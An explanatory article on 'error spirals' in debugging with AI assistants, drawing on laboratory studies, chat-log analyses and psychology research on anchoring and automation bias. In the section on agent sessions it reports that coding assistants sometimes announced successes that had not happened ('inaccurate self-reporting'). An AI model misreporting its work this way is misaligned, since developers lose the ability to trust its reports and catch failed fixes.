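# Error spirals in debugging with AI assistants, and when to disengage

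## What is an error spiral in a debugging session?

An error spiral is a series of debugging attempts in which each fix builds on an earlier wrong diagnosis, and nobody questions that diagnosis when the fixes fail. An attempt is one cycle of proposed fix, test and result. Many developers now debug with an AI assistant, a system built on a large language model that they consult by chat or inside the code editor. The assistant is often right, but when it is wrong and nobody notices, developer and assistant can spend an hour or more repairing fixes that rest on the mistake.

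### Debugging as a search for a cause

In the textbook chapter *Debugging*, Ko distinguishes three meanings of the word "bug". A defect is code that may make the program misbehave. A fault is the wrong state the program enters when it runs that code, and a failure is the misbehaviour that somebody sees. Suppose a program should count from 1 to 10 but starts at 0. The defect is the line that sets the starting value, the fault is the 0 in memory, and the failure is the 0 on the screen. The developer usually knows only the failure, and has to search back from it to the defect through what may be millions of executed instructions.

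Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, borrows a procedure for this search from the natural sciences. The developer observes the failure, forms a hypothesis that fits the observations, derives a prediction from it, and runs an experiment that could disprove the prediction. The developer refines the hypothesis if the prediction holds and looks for another if it fails. The loop ends when the hypothesis explains all the observations so far and predicts new ones, such as the failure disappearing with the fix. Zeller reserves the word "diagnosis" for such a hypothesis. By this standard, an assistant's first explanation in a session is still a hypothesis, however firmly it is worded.

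In Zeller's example, a small sorting program receives 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. One hypothesis is that the data are still correct when they reach the sorting function, so the fault must be inside it. A debugger, a tool that pauses a running program for inspection, shows that the function receives 11, 14 and a stray 0. This refutes the hypothesis and moves the search to the line that calls the function, where the program miscounts its input by one. Correcting the count eliminates the failure.

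The procedure doesn't supply good hypotheses, though. Ko warns that a developer can spend hours on hypotheses that are completely wrong, even without AI.

Professionals rarely follow the procedure exactly. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched seven professional developers debug their own projects and analysed recordings of five more who stream their work online, covering 17 tasks and 11 hours in total. None of the twelve stated a formal hypothesis. They voiced loose speculations and used them to decide where to look next, while building a mental model of what the program does and where it goes wrong. They aimed for a model just good enough to fix the bug.

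Building that model took 57% of their time on average, while reproducing the failure took 12%, writing the fix 13% and checking it 18%. The more relevant finding for error spirals is that in 9 of the 17 tasks, the developer tested a first fix and then went back to the model rather than simply adding another patch on top. One developer had four candidate explanations but held off checking any of them, and instead worked down through the program layer by layer "to try to not to jump to conclusions". Li and Coblenz want students to learn the same restraint. Their sample is small, and they deliberately left out streamed sessions dominated by AI-generated debugging, so the study is best read as a baseline for how experts debug when they do most of the thinking themselves.

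*Theory of Troubleshooting* (Starr and Storey, 2025) describes what troubleshooting feels like to developers, based on interviews with 27 professionals, most with more than a decade of experience. In their account, troubleshooting starts when the program does something that the developer's mental model cannot explain. Developers get out of the confusion by "poking and seeing", which means making a small change and watching what happens. One interviewee, a technical coach, insists on changing one tiny thing at a time, because after several simultaneous changes nobody can tell which mattered.

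The interviewees also said they go wrong when they mistake a new problem for an old one it resembles, and solve the old one. Their remedy is to question every assumption about how the system works, including the one that everybody has taken for granted. These are recollections, and people may well remember themselves as more methodical than they were.

### What an assistant changes

An assistant bases each answer on its context, the text the model takes as input. This normally contains the earlier conversation, including the assistant's own suggestions. An agent is an assistant that also edits files and runs code, repeatedly reading the results and choosing the next step.

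Agents can be good at diagnosis. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 375 benchmark failures in three systems made up of many small services. The strongest model tested, Qwen3.7-Plus, ranked the faulty service first in 85.4% of cases when it had only the data and the means to write its own analysis code. The benchmark contains just five types of failure, so real incidents may well be harder. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer's account of one night, describes an everyday success. Roughly 44 automated tests had stopped running, and the agent found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature flag (a switch that changes a program's behaviour without new code) that morning. The engineer would once have set aside an hour for the job.

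So a developer has good reason to take a first diagnosis seriously, though in Luo and colleagues' cases it would have pointed to the wrong service about one time in seven.

Starr and Storey's interviewees felt stuck when they ran out of things to try, and several asked for help only then. An AI assistant will keep suggesting things to try for as long as someone asks, so people may never get the stuck feeling that used to prompt them to ask a colleague.

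### Spirals and slow progress

A debugging session can be long without being a spiral. The longest task that Li and Coblenz observed took 2 hours and 25 minutes, but the search kept getting narrower. A developer who knew less than 5% of a very large codebase was investigating a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. The developer spent 52 minutes finding out which change had introduced the problem, 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes and 13 minutes reproducing the failure in a narrower setting, then discovered that the latest version had already fixed it.

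According to one of Starr and Storey's interviewees, a dead end that rules out some possible causes is progress because the developer has learned something, but a series of dead ends that each lead back to the start is not. In an error spiral, failures rule out very little because everyone treats them as flaws in the latest patch rather than as evidence against the underlying diagnosis.

An error spiral resembles "thrashing", a category in *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work inside code editors. A thrashing agent jumps back and forth between alternative fixes without measurable progress, while an error spiral stays with one explanation and can look quite orderly from outside. The "hallucination loop" that researchers have described in recorded sessions is more similar to an error spiral than thrashing is.

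This makes an error spiral hard to detect automatically. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for controlling the cost of coding agents, a language model reads a digest of the agent's recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. Repeating the same kind of edit, test or failure counts as stuck, while changing failures, a narrowing problem or new hypotheses count as progress. This rule should catch an agent that hits the same error ten times. It is less reliable for an error spiral, because patches cause new failures, which the rule counts as progress. A stricter test would be whether anyone knows more about the cause than they did before the last attempt.

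### The midnight orders: an invented example

In an invented example, a shop in Berlin runs a nightly report at half past midnight to total the previous day's sales. In early November, the accountant notices that some orders from just before midnight are missing from every report. The developer describes the problem to an AI assistant and pastes in the code.

The spiral begins with a wrong diagnosis. The assistant confidently blames the report job and the job that imports website orders for writing to the same table at once. It proposes a lock, which makes each process wait until the other has finished. The guess is plausible, since such collisions can make data vanish and both jobs run around midnight. But nobody tests it. If it were right, some late orders should survive on nights when the two jobs don't overlap, and the past week's orders would show whether any did.

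Real assistants make this kind of mistake. In the 2026 talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, describes outages in which a cache breaks. The cache stores saved work so that the servers don't have to repeat computations. When it breaks, the graphs show requests doubling at the moment errors appear. Claude concludes every time that demand has grown and the team needs more servers, which fits the graph just as the collision fits the midnight orders. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, and expects that a newcomer to the team would believe it at once.

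The next stage is *ambiguous feedback*. On the night after the developer adds the lock, nobody orders anything after eleven. The report is complete, and the developer tells the assistant that the fix worked. But with no late orders to lose, the report would have been complete without the lock too, so the test could not have refuted the diagnosis. The lock is still treated as a success, and the context now contains a message saying that it worked.

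Two nights later, three late orders are missing, and the *patches on patches* begin. The collision still seems to be the cause, so the question is now why the lock sometimes fails. Attempt two adds retries in case the import job gives up waiting, but the orders stay missing. Attempt three adds a ten-minute delay in case the report still starts too early. Then one of the retries writes an order twice, and attempt four filters out duplicates. Each patch makes sense only if the first diagnosis is right.

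By now the developer has lost the *last known state*. Three files and the nightly schedule have changed, with no saved version in between. Some orders are missing, others have been duplicated, and nobody can tell which symptoms come from the original fault. For this situation, Zeller recommends keeping a written logbook of hypotheses, experiments and results. He compares debugging without one to playing Mastermind, the code-guessing game, from memory.

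The developer exits the spiral on the fifth day by going back to the code from before the first patch and listing the missing orders with their times. All of them fall between 23:00 and midnight, and no order from that hour has got through since the Sunday the clocks went back. When the developer runs the query by hand in the afternoon, with no other process using the table, it drops the same orders, which rules out the collision theory.

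The database stores times in UTC, the international reference time. A one-line change would fix the query, which converts the start of the day correctly but subtracts a fixed two hours for the end of the day. Two hours is right for Berlin in summer but an hour too much in winter, so each winter day's window closes at 23:00 and the next one opens at midnight.

A real session recorded in a laboratory in early 2025 followed much the same course. Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, gave student developers with some industry experience an unfamiliar codebase to extend. One of them asked ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, how to link two functions. ChatGPT misjudged which layer of the program a piece of code belonged to and recommended calling it directly. The student made the change, considered that part finished and moved on. The error surfaced only in later testing,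 and the student spent the next hour on it, asking ChatGPT for help in several different ways without correcting the original misunderstanding. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a single session can show that the pattern occurs but not how often.

Nobody reopened the diagnosis of the midnight orders, although running the query by hand would have settled the question in minutes and was possible on the first day. The developer may have favored the first explanation because it came first (anchoring) and kept to it after the evidence turned against it (fixation). The assistant may also have contributed, because its context contained the wrong diagnosis and a report that it had worked.

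To disengage is to stop pursuing the current line with the assistant and restart the conversation, change method or work by hand. After attempt one, the developer had no visible reason to do so, since the report was correct. Attempt two gave a reason, because late orders had gone missing with the lock in place, and going back to the original code would still have been easy. By attempt four, stopping also meant untangling the patches. Zeller suggests limiting informal debugging to ten minutes, after which the developer should write the problem down and proceed formally. That rule is meant for somebody working alone, and an assistant can produce several plausible fixes in ten minutes.

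## What do recorded debugging sessions show?

Researchers described something like error spirals soon after the first AI assistants for programmers appeared. In 2022, Vaithilingam and colleagues studied 24 programmers using an early GitHub Copilot, which completed code as the user typed and had no chat. According to Sato's summary in *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), Copilot did not reliably make the programmers faster or more successful, and they struggled to understand and repair the code it suggested. Vaithilingam's team wrote of "debugging rabbit holes". Copilot has changed so much since then that the observation is mostly of historical interest.

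### Nine buggy programs and a proof checker

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) recorded how programmers used an AI model's answers while debugging. Volunteers had up to two hours to repair nine buggy programs. The bugs ranged from an absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged to a search routine that could run forever. Ten volunteers could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, through a chat window, and fifteen worked without AI. Neither group could search the web.

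The programs were in Eiffel, a language in which programmers write "contracts", formal statements of what each routine requires and guarantees. A program prover then tries to prove that the code meets its contracts. A fix passes only if it works for every input the contract allows, not just the inputs someone thought to test. The researchers watched about 50 hours of screen recordings to see how people arrived at their fixes.

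The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. GPT-4o mini seemed to save some time on the easier bugs and on the second hardest, but nobody who used it solved the hardest. The researchers worried about the tasks that people never solved, because AI users spent far too much time on them going in a useless direction.

In several of these sessions, Huang and colleagues saw a pattern they call a *hallucination loop*. The model suggests a wrong fix, the programmer tries it, and the prover rejects it. The programmer then tries to repair the fix, and the prover rejects that too. This typically happened on the two hardest bugs, and after several rounds the programmer usually still did not understand the cause.

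In the invented case of the midnight orders, a useless fix looked successful because the night was quiet. The prover ruled out that kind of mistake, but people still got into loops. A rejected fix may have a wrong detail or rest on a wrong diagnosis, and the rejection alone doesn't show which. So clear feedback probably isn't enough to prevent an error spiral, though it should stop a developer from recording a failed fix as a success.

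The recordings contained some related problems:

- In a *noisy solution*, the model's answer contains the right correction among irrelevant ones. On the hardest bug, one participant received a list of supposed issues and possible fixes, tried them one by one, and gave up in frustration before reaching the correct one.
- *Neutrality* is the model's habit of presenting good and worthless suggestions side by side, with no indication of which is more likely to help.
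- *Timidity* is a fault of the programmer, who submits small variations of a failed AI fix to the prover without reasoning about why it failed.

Participants sent an average of 2.8 prompts for tasks they solved and 3.6 for tasks they did not. Conversations were short on average in both cases, and the difference was small. A programmer can spend a long time tinkering with one bad suggestion without sending another message, so chat length is a poor measure of how long someone has been stuck.

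Experience made a larger difference. Among people with less than five years of programming experience, those with AI clearly solved more tasks than those without, but among more experienced people, those without AI did better. Novices with AI sent an average of 25 prompts, apparently over the whole session, while experienced users sent 4.9. Novices also used the model's output about ten times each, compared with 0.9 times for experienced users.

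The experienced programmers barely used the chatbot, and misleading answers to five prompts in two hours can hardly explain everything they failed to solve. Only ten participants used AI, so a few weaker ones could have produced the same gap. Huang and colleagues conjecture that people who know Eiffel very well may benefit most, because they recognise bad suggestions quickly.

They sorted the AI users into types as well:

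| Type | How the person used the model |
|---|---|
| Independent | Ignored it |
| Prejudiced | Built a theory of their own into the prompt, such as "it is the contract that is buggy" |
| Searcher | Asked about the language, as in a reference book, and never requested a fix |
| Copy-paster | Requested code and pasted it in with little change |
| Follower | Tried the suggestions one after another, working from them rather than pasting them unquestioned |
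| Collaborator | Supplied code and prover output, judged each suggestion and adapted it |

People stayed in the same type throughout, except for some who became quitters. Collaborators did best, while followers and the prejudiced had almost no direct success. Ten people across six types are too few to rank the types, but the prejudiced type is relevant to error spirals because the first wrong diagnosis can come from the developer, and the assistant then elaborates on it.

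The study has other weaknesses. Four of the 29 volunteers never turned up, and all four were in the AI group. The researchers put this down to bad luck, but the two groups may have differed in more than their access to AI. The scores are also poor evidence of how today's assistants would perform. GPT-4o mini is weak by today's standard and had limited knowledge of Eiffel, a rare language, and a current agent could run the prover itself and read the result. The loop depends less on the model, since it can arise whenever an assistant gives a plausible wrong answer and a person keeps trying to repair it.

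### Ten students and seven ways to get stuck

The student in the previous section who lost an hour to a wrong answer from ChatGPT took part in a laboratory study of ten advanced students. Anderson and colleagues gave five of them ChatGPT and web search, and the other five only web search. Each student had up to three hours to repair the user registration in a 35,000-line program.

Nine of the ten students got stuck at least once. The other student worked without AI and began by trying out the existing registration form and tracing what happened through the code. This student finished in 29 minutes, faster than anyone else. The researchers identified seven causes of getting stuck.

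| Cause | One student's case | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Too little understanding | Without AI, the student kept searching for examples of a function that the task required them to write | Forty minutes into the session, the student worked out what the function needed and quickly found a usable example |
| Flawed understanding | The student misjudged how the web page connected to the other code, and repeated the mistake in prompts to ChatGPT | The student never finished |
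| Flawed plan | The student made a plan with ChatGPT, and the editor flagged the resulting code as faulty | ChatGPT suggested a different structure that avoided the problem |
| Knowing what to do but not how | The student wanted to use a debugger and spent half an hour trying to make ChatGPT's generic instructions work | The student printed values to the screen instead, and finished just in time |
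| Faulty code from a good plan | The database rejected a new user with an error message | ChatGPT explained that the email address was already in the database |
| Failure to look back | Without AI, the student never questioned a wrong picture of the program's architecture | The student stayed stuck |
| Looking back without finding an explanation | The student had made every change, but the registration page still showed an error | After some poking around, the student noticed that the code did not return an identifier |

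ChatGPT was sometimes right when the student was wrong. The student with the rejected email address did not believe ChatGPT's explanation at first, but confirmed it by logging what the program was doing. Another student misread good advice, changed the wrong function and came back with the resulting error. ChatGPT stuck to its original advice, and the student understood it after more discussion.

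This makes it hard to judge an assistant by whether it changes its diagnosis. Sticking to a diagnosis helps when it is right, but a wrong one can sound just as firm. In the better outcomes, students usually brought in evidence from outside the conversation. ChatGPT later suggested that the student who had misread the advice change the wrong interface (a definition of what data a piece of code handles), because it did not have all the interfaces. This time the student held off on the change, read the code and supplied the missing definitions, and ChatGPT eventually proposed the right solution.

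The student who lost an hour also gave ChatGPT a piece of code and the exact error message, but that was not enough. Anderson and colleagues conclude that AI can keep people stuck when they and the assistant share a misunderstanding.

People also got stuck for long periods without AI. One student in the web-only group knew which line to change but spent 30 minutes searching for the correct database command, then gave up and moved on to another part of the task. Any estimate of the time lost to error spirals has to allow for the time developers would have lost anyway.

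Three of the five students with ChatGPT completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The results may differ because the students had GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, and worked in a widely used programming language. The type of task may also have mattered, since much of the students' work was writing missing code, whereas the Eiffel programmers had to find faults. But one changed outcome in each group would have produced a tie, so the two results may not conflict.

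### Wrong leads in larger experiments

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues describe a much larger experiment, run in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. The first task was to add a feature to a Java web application, and some participants used an AI assistant of their choice. The application already contained a bug, so they also had to do some debugging. AI users finished faster overall, but one participant wrote afterwards that using GitHub Copilot had led them to pursue the wrong problem during the initial debugging and wasted their time.

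A student in the same experiment found AI good at new features but "terrible at bug-fixing". The assistant had missed that a call for retrieving data added to the existing data instead of replacing it. By contrast, a hobbyist with no professional Java experience credited Copilot with critical clues about where to start debugging. These voluntary remarks about tools from 2024 can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that an assistant can send a developer in the wrong direction at the start, before there is a failed fix to learn from.

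Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, asked 76 people, most of them recruited from university courses, to watch recordings of their own work and label each stretch of it. The share of stretches labelled as reading and comprehension was about 15 percentage points lower for AI users than for the others, and the share labelled as running code was about 10 points higher. The professionals Li and Coblenz observed spent more than half their time building a mental model of the program, work that the AI users seem to have cut back.

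The comparison is flawed because the researchers put people who rarely or never used AI into the group without it, and the two groups may have worked differently anyway. The tasks also lasted only 25 minutes, and a developer in a hurry will naturally run code before reading it.

Some of Wu and colleagues' participants blamed themselves when the AI's code failed. One spent three minutes checking whether their laptop was broken. Another assumed that ChatGPT was always right, so the prompt must have been wrong. A developer who rewords a prompt for an hour is making the same mistake but losing much more time. The evidence on why people defer to an assistant in this way extends well beyond these interviews.

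### Measuring the debugging loop in 11,579 sessions

Laboratory sessions have people work on unfamiliar code under time pressure. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work, using 11,579 chat sessions from September 2024 to March 2026. The sessions come from 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside their code editors. A tool saved their chat histories alongside their code, and the developers had posted both publicly on GitHub.

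A language model labelled each of the 74,998 developer messages by its purpose. Developers described a symptom in words in about 15% of the messages and pasted an error log in 9%. In another 3.8%, they reported that an earlier fix had failed ("error persistence"). They sometimes wrote only "still stuck", and they seldom suggested a cause in the code, which left the diagnosis to the assistant.

To find out which messages tend to follow which, Tang and colleagues calculated a ratio called *lift*. For a message of type *i* followed by one of type *j*, it is

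lift(*i* → *j*) = P(*j* given *i*) / P(*j*)

The numerator is the chance that the developer's next message is of type *j* when the current one is of type *i*. The denominator is how common type *j* is overall. A lift of 1 means *j* is as likely as usual after *i*, and a lift of 2 means it is twice as likely.

Users were 2.87 times as likely as usual to report a failed fix after describing a symptom, and 1.70 times as likely as usual to describe a symptom after reporting a failed fix. The researchers call this pattern a debugging loop. After reporting one failed fix, users were 5.19 times as likely as usual to report another.

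Even after a symptom description or a report of a failed fix, the next message usually doesn't report a failed fix. Such reports make up 3.8% of all messages, so a lift of 2.87 means that roughly 11% of symptom descriptions are followed by one. After a report of a failed fix, the chance of another is around one in five. The last two figures are approximate because a message can have several labels.

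Some of the lift would appear even without spirals, because messages about failures cluster in debugging sessions and so follow one another more often than their overall frequency would predict. Every type of message in the study was more likely than usual to follow a message of the same type. The labels also don't distinguish a developer who has ruled out three causes from one who has tried three patches based on the same wrong idea, because both report three failed fixes.

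Tang and colleagues also looked for typical kinds of session among the 4,864 with at least four messages. About a fifth fell into a group they call "failure-driven debugging". These sessions usually began with a change that caused unexpected behaviour, and the share of messages reporting failure rose from 44% to 60% as they went on. An error spiral would fit this pattern, but so would a hard bug that the developer eventually solved. The groups overlapped heavily, and the typical debugging session was only six to eight messages long.

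Tang and colleagues compared the last message of each session with the first message of the next one in the same project. Developers who started a new chat mostly carried on with the same kind of work, but the lift from one report of a failed fix to another fell from 5.19 within sessions to 1.19 across the break. The researchers infer that people use session breaks to clear accumulated context, not mainly to change tasks.

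The inference is reasonable, but the drop doesn't show that a new chat solves the bug. A developer with the same unsolved bug wouldn't open a new conversation with "It still doesn't work". They would have to describe the symptom again, and the classifier would count that as a symptom description instead of a failed fix.

A message such as "still stuck" also gives the assistant little useful information. Sato examined 18 public accounts of people building software with AI and looked at which corrections took effect at once. In the four clearest comparisons, the successful corrections included a condition that the next version would either meet or fail, which a bare report that something is broken lacks.

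A beginner in Sato's collection rebuilt the same project three times because they could not read the generated code well enough to see what had broken. A journalist changed her approach only after her partner told her that she was going about the task the wrong way. Both users wrote their own accounts afterwards.

### Agents, and the missing count

The editor study left out command-line agents, which can make many changes between two messages from the developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It covers 20,574 sessions up to April 2026 and overlaps with the editor study because both draw on the same public chat histories. The researchers used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the assistant had done, and they checked a sample by hand.

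In 11.56% of the episodes, the assistant had misread the code, the state of the system or its technical behaviour. This category, "wrong project diagnosis", covers roughly 1,860 episodes, or about one for every eleven sessions. The logs contain a resolution for only 9.33% of all episodes, and in nine out of ten of those the developer had to correct the assistant explicitly. Developers may have resolved some of the others by repairing the code by hand, which would leave no sign in the chat.

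This method is poorly suited to finding error spirals because it counts a wrong diagnosis only when the developer objects to it. In a spiral, the developer accepts the diagnosis and objects to the failed patches, which would probably put the episode in a different category. It might be counted as "faulty implementation" (18% of episodes) or "inaccurate self-reporting" (23%), which includes cases where the assistant announced a success that had not happened.

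*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent collection, with almost 18,000 agent sessions as of September 2026. Debugging accounts for 12.1% of the developers' prompts. In about half of all turns, developers correct the agent, reject its work, report a failure or interrupt it. Even so, a language model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. Developers can evidently object often and still get the work done, so the share of turns with objections does not measure how often spirals occur.

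The high ratings may be inflated because the data can miss failed sessions. The tool behind SWE-chat attaches each record to a commit, a saved version of the code, and a developer who spends an evening in a spiral and then throws everything away may never make one. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if users had abandoned 20% of all sessions and each of these counted as zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

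It is unknown how often experts get into error spirals with current tools. The laboratory studies tested models from 2024, mostly with students or small groups. The logs are newer, but they come from early adopters who share their work publicly, and they don't include a measure of users' skill. SWE-chat describes many users as "expert nitpickers", but the label refers to people who keep a stable goal and correct the agent meticulously, whatever their experience.

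To count spirals, researchers would need to know the true cause of each bug and compare it with what the developer and the assistant believed at each attempt. SWE-chat may make this possible, because it links conversations to code. Researchers could start from the commit that fixed a bug and work backwards through the session, counting the attempts based on a different explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

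## Why do experts keep following a wrong suggestion?

An error spiral lasts only as long as someone keeps accepting the wrong diagnosis, even though that person may have years of experience and every means of testing it. Psychologists have studied this sort of persistence since the 1940s, mostly with tasks unrelated to programming. They have named several mechanisms that could act at different points in a debugging session, and a single episode often fits two or three of them.

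### The pull of the first answer

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment on anchoring. People watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the 10 and 45% among people who saw the 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

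An assistant's diagnosis carries information, so it should change a developer's opinion somewhat, but it is hard to say how much is too much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of AI predictions on experts in another field, pathology. Its 28 participants, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI prediction shown. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The AI was a working image-recognition model, highly accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest.

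Researchers who study advice often calculate a "weight of advice":

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

*I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, then sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach's team used regression to estimate similar weights, and found 0.55 for the pathologists' own earlier estimates and 0.44 for the AI's predictions. The predictions' weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

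Those weights aren't unreasonable in themselves. Suppose that neither the person nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, with variances σ_I² and σ_A². The final estimate is then most accurate when

w = σ_I² / (σ_I² + σ_A²)

which is one half if both are equally good. People typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, according to earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, so the pathologists came closer to this benchmark than most. But the AI also pulled their estimates when following it made them worse. The pull was weaker in those cases, which suggests that the pathologists partly recognised bad predictions and still couldn't disregard them.

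A developer who suspects a time-zone error and is then told that two jobs are colliding can't average the two diagnoses and has to investigate one first. In debugging, anchoring probably affects which files people open and which causes never occur to them. Thoughtworks' *In-line assistance* (2023), a memo on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a similar effect: once developers have seen a code suggestion, they find it hard to unsee and have more trouble thinking of other solutions. The memo gives a practitioner's impression of early code-completion tools and includes no measurements of the effect.

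### Deferring to a machine

The advice also comes from a machine, and people can misjudge machines, including AI assistants, by relying on them too much or too little. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse".

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation research. In one that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the monitor could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

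The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these *omission errors*. On another six occasions, the monitor recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it an average of 3.92 times. These were *commission errors*. In debugging, a developer makes a commission error by applying the recommended fix without checking the diagnosis against the code or the logs, which can start an error spiral. An omission error would be overlooking a cause because the assistant didn't list it.

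The students put the monitor's reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, so exaggerated trust in it doesn't explain the result. Those who felt the monitor had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, so they may have stopped treating the checking as their job.

Even so, the monitor was useful. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the monitor alone was right about 88 events, so the students, despite having perfect instruments in front of them, on balance added almost nothing to its accuracy.

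Rosbach's pathologists deferred less often. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, a pathologist moved an estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, or about 7% of the assisted assessments. The AI still reduced the average error overall, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

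The 7% understates the danger of a wrong prediction, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. But some of the 38 assessments may have changed anyway, since people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and without a second unaided round there is no way to tell how many.

The pathologists made 19 of these mistakes with the countdown and 19 without it, but their estimates in those cases were further off under time pressure (27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4). With so few cases, the difference could be chance. The evidence that they relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger, because it comes from nearly all the assessments.

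*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On ordinary product-development tasks, those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. The experiment also included a business case designed so that GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to support one answer, but details in the interview notes supported a different one. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the case, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI.

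All the consultants had the same spreadsheet and notes, so the AI users had what they needed to catch the mistake. The percentages describe only GPT-4, and a current model might well solve the hard case. But it looked much like work GPT-4 did well, and programmers still face the same problem, because a bug that an assistant will misdiagnose can look just like one it will fix in a minute.

### Looking for evidence that fits

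Once a developer has accepted a diagnosis, it influences which tests they run. Peter Wason's 1960 experiment shows how this can go wrong. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted, and they announced the rule when they felt sure. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "going up in twos", and tested it with sets like 8, 10, 12, which always fitted the real rule too. Only six of the 29 got the rule right at their first announcement. The others could have discovered that a guess like "going up in twos" was too narrow by trying a set that broke it, such as 1, 2, 3.

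Testing the midnight orders on a quiet night produced the same kind of evidence, since the test could not have failed. A developer can also get this kind of evidence from the assistant. If they ask why the lock sometimes fails, it will probably list reasons why locks fail. The "prejudiced" users in Huang and colleagues' study were in effect asking such questions from the start, because they wrote their own theories into their prompts.

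Testing a case where the diagnosis predicts success isn't always a mistake. On a night with late orders, the same check could have shown that the lock didn't work.

### When a good idea hides a better one

In the 1940s, Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles in which they had to measure out a quantity of water using jugs of fixed sizes. One method solved the first five. It also worked on the next two, but over 80% of participants missed a simpler solution to those. The old method failed on the last puzzle, though the simpler one solved it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recount in *Inflexibility of Experts* that 64% of participants failed the last puzzle, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set.

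Luchins's participants had practised for a few minutes, which hardly makes them experts. Bilalić's team therefore repeated the idea with strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two ways to win, a famous five-move sequence and a less familiar one that takes three moves, and asked for the shortest. Every player soon noticed the famous sequence and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find it saw a nearly identical position in which one piece had moved, so that the famous sequence no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by the same three researchers, gives the results:

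| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0% |

When the familiar win was on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. That is a drop of three standard deviations in playing strength, and a player that much weaker would almost never beat the stronger one.

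The researchers then tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters. These players said, apparently sincerely, that they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar win. A developer who says "I've considered other causes" may likewise have spent the whole time in the same two files.

The effect has a limit. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it and gradually looked away from that part of the board.

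If debugging is similar to chess, an experienced developer should quickly drop a suggestion that breaks the program, but would be more likely to keep following one that makes the failure rarer or removes one of two symptoms. We can't tell from chess whether this is true, because the players got no feedback while they were thinking, whereas a developer can run the program.

### Carrying on with the plan

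Aviation researchers use the term *plan continuation* for a pilot's tendency to press on towards the destination after conditions have worsened. One possible reason is reluctance to waste the journey so far. In 2002, Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare tested this in a flight simulator by having pilots meet bad weather either early or late in a trip. Pilots who met the weather early flew into it for longer before diverting and were more optimistic about it, even though they had less of a journey to waste. Pilots with more flying experience diverted sooner. The researchers concluded that misjudging the weather probably mattered more than reluctance to waste the journey.

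By the same logic, a developer who blames the latest patch every time may not be stubborn, because anyone who believes the diagnosis will see each failure as a fault in the patch.

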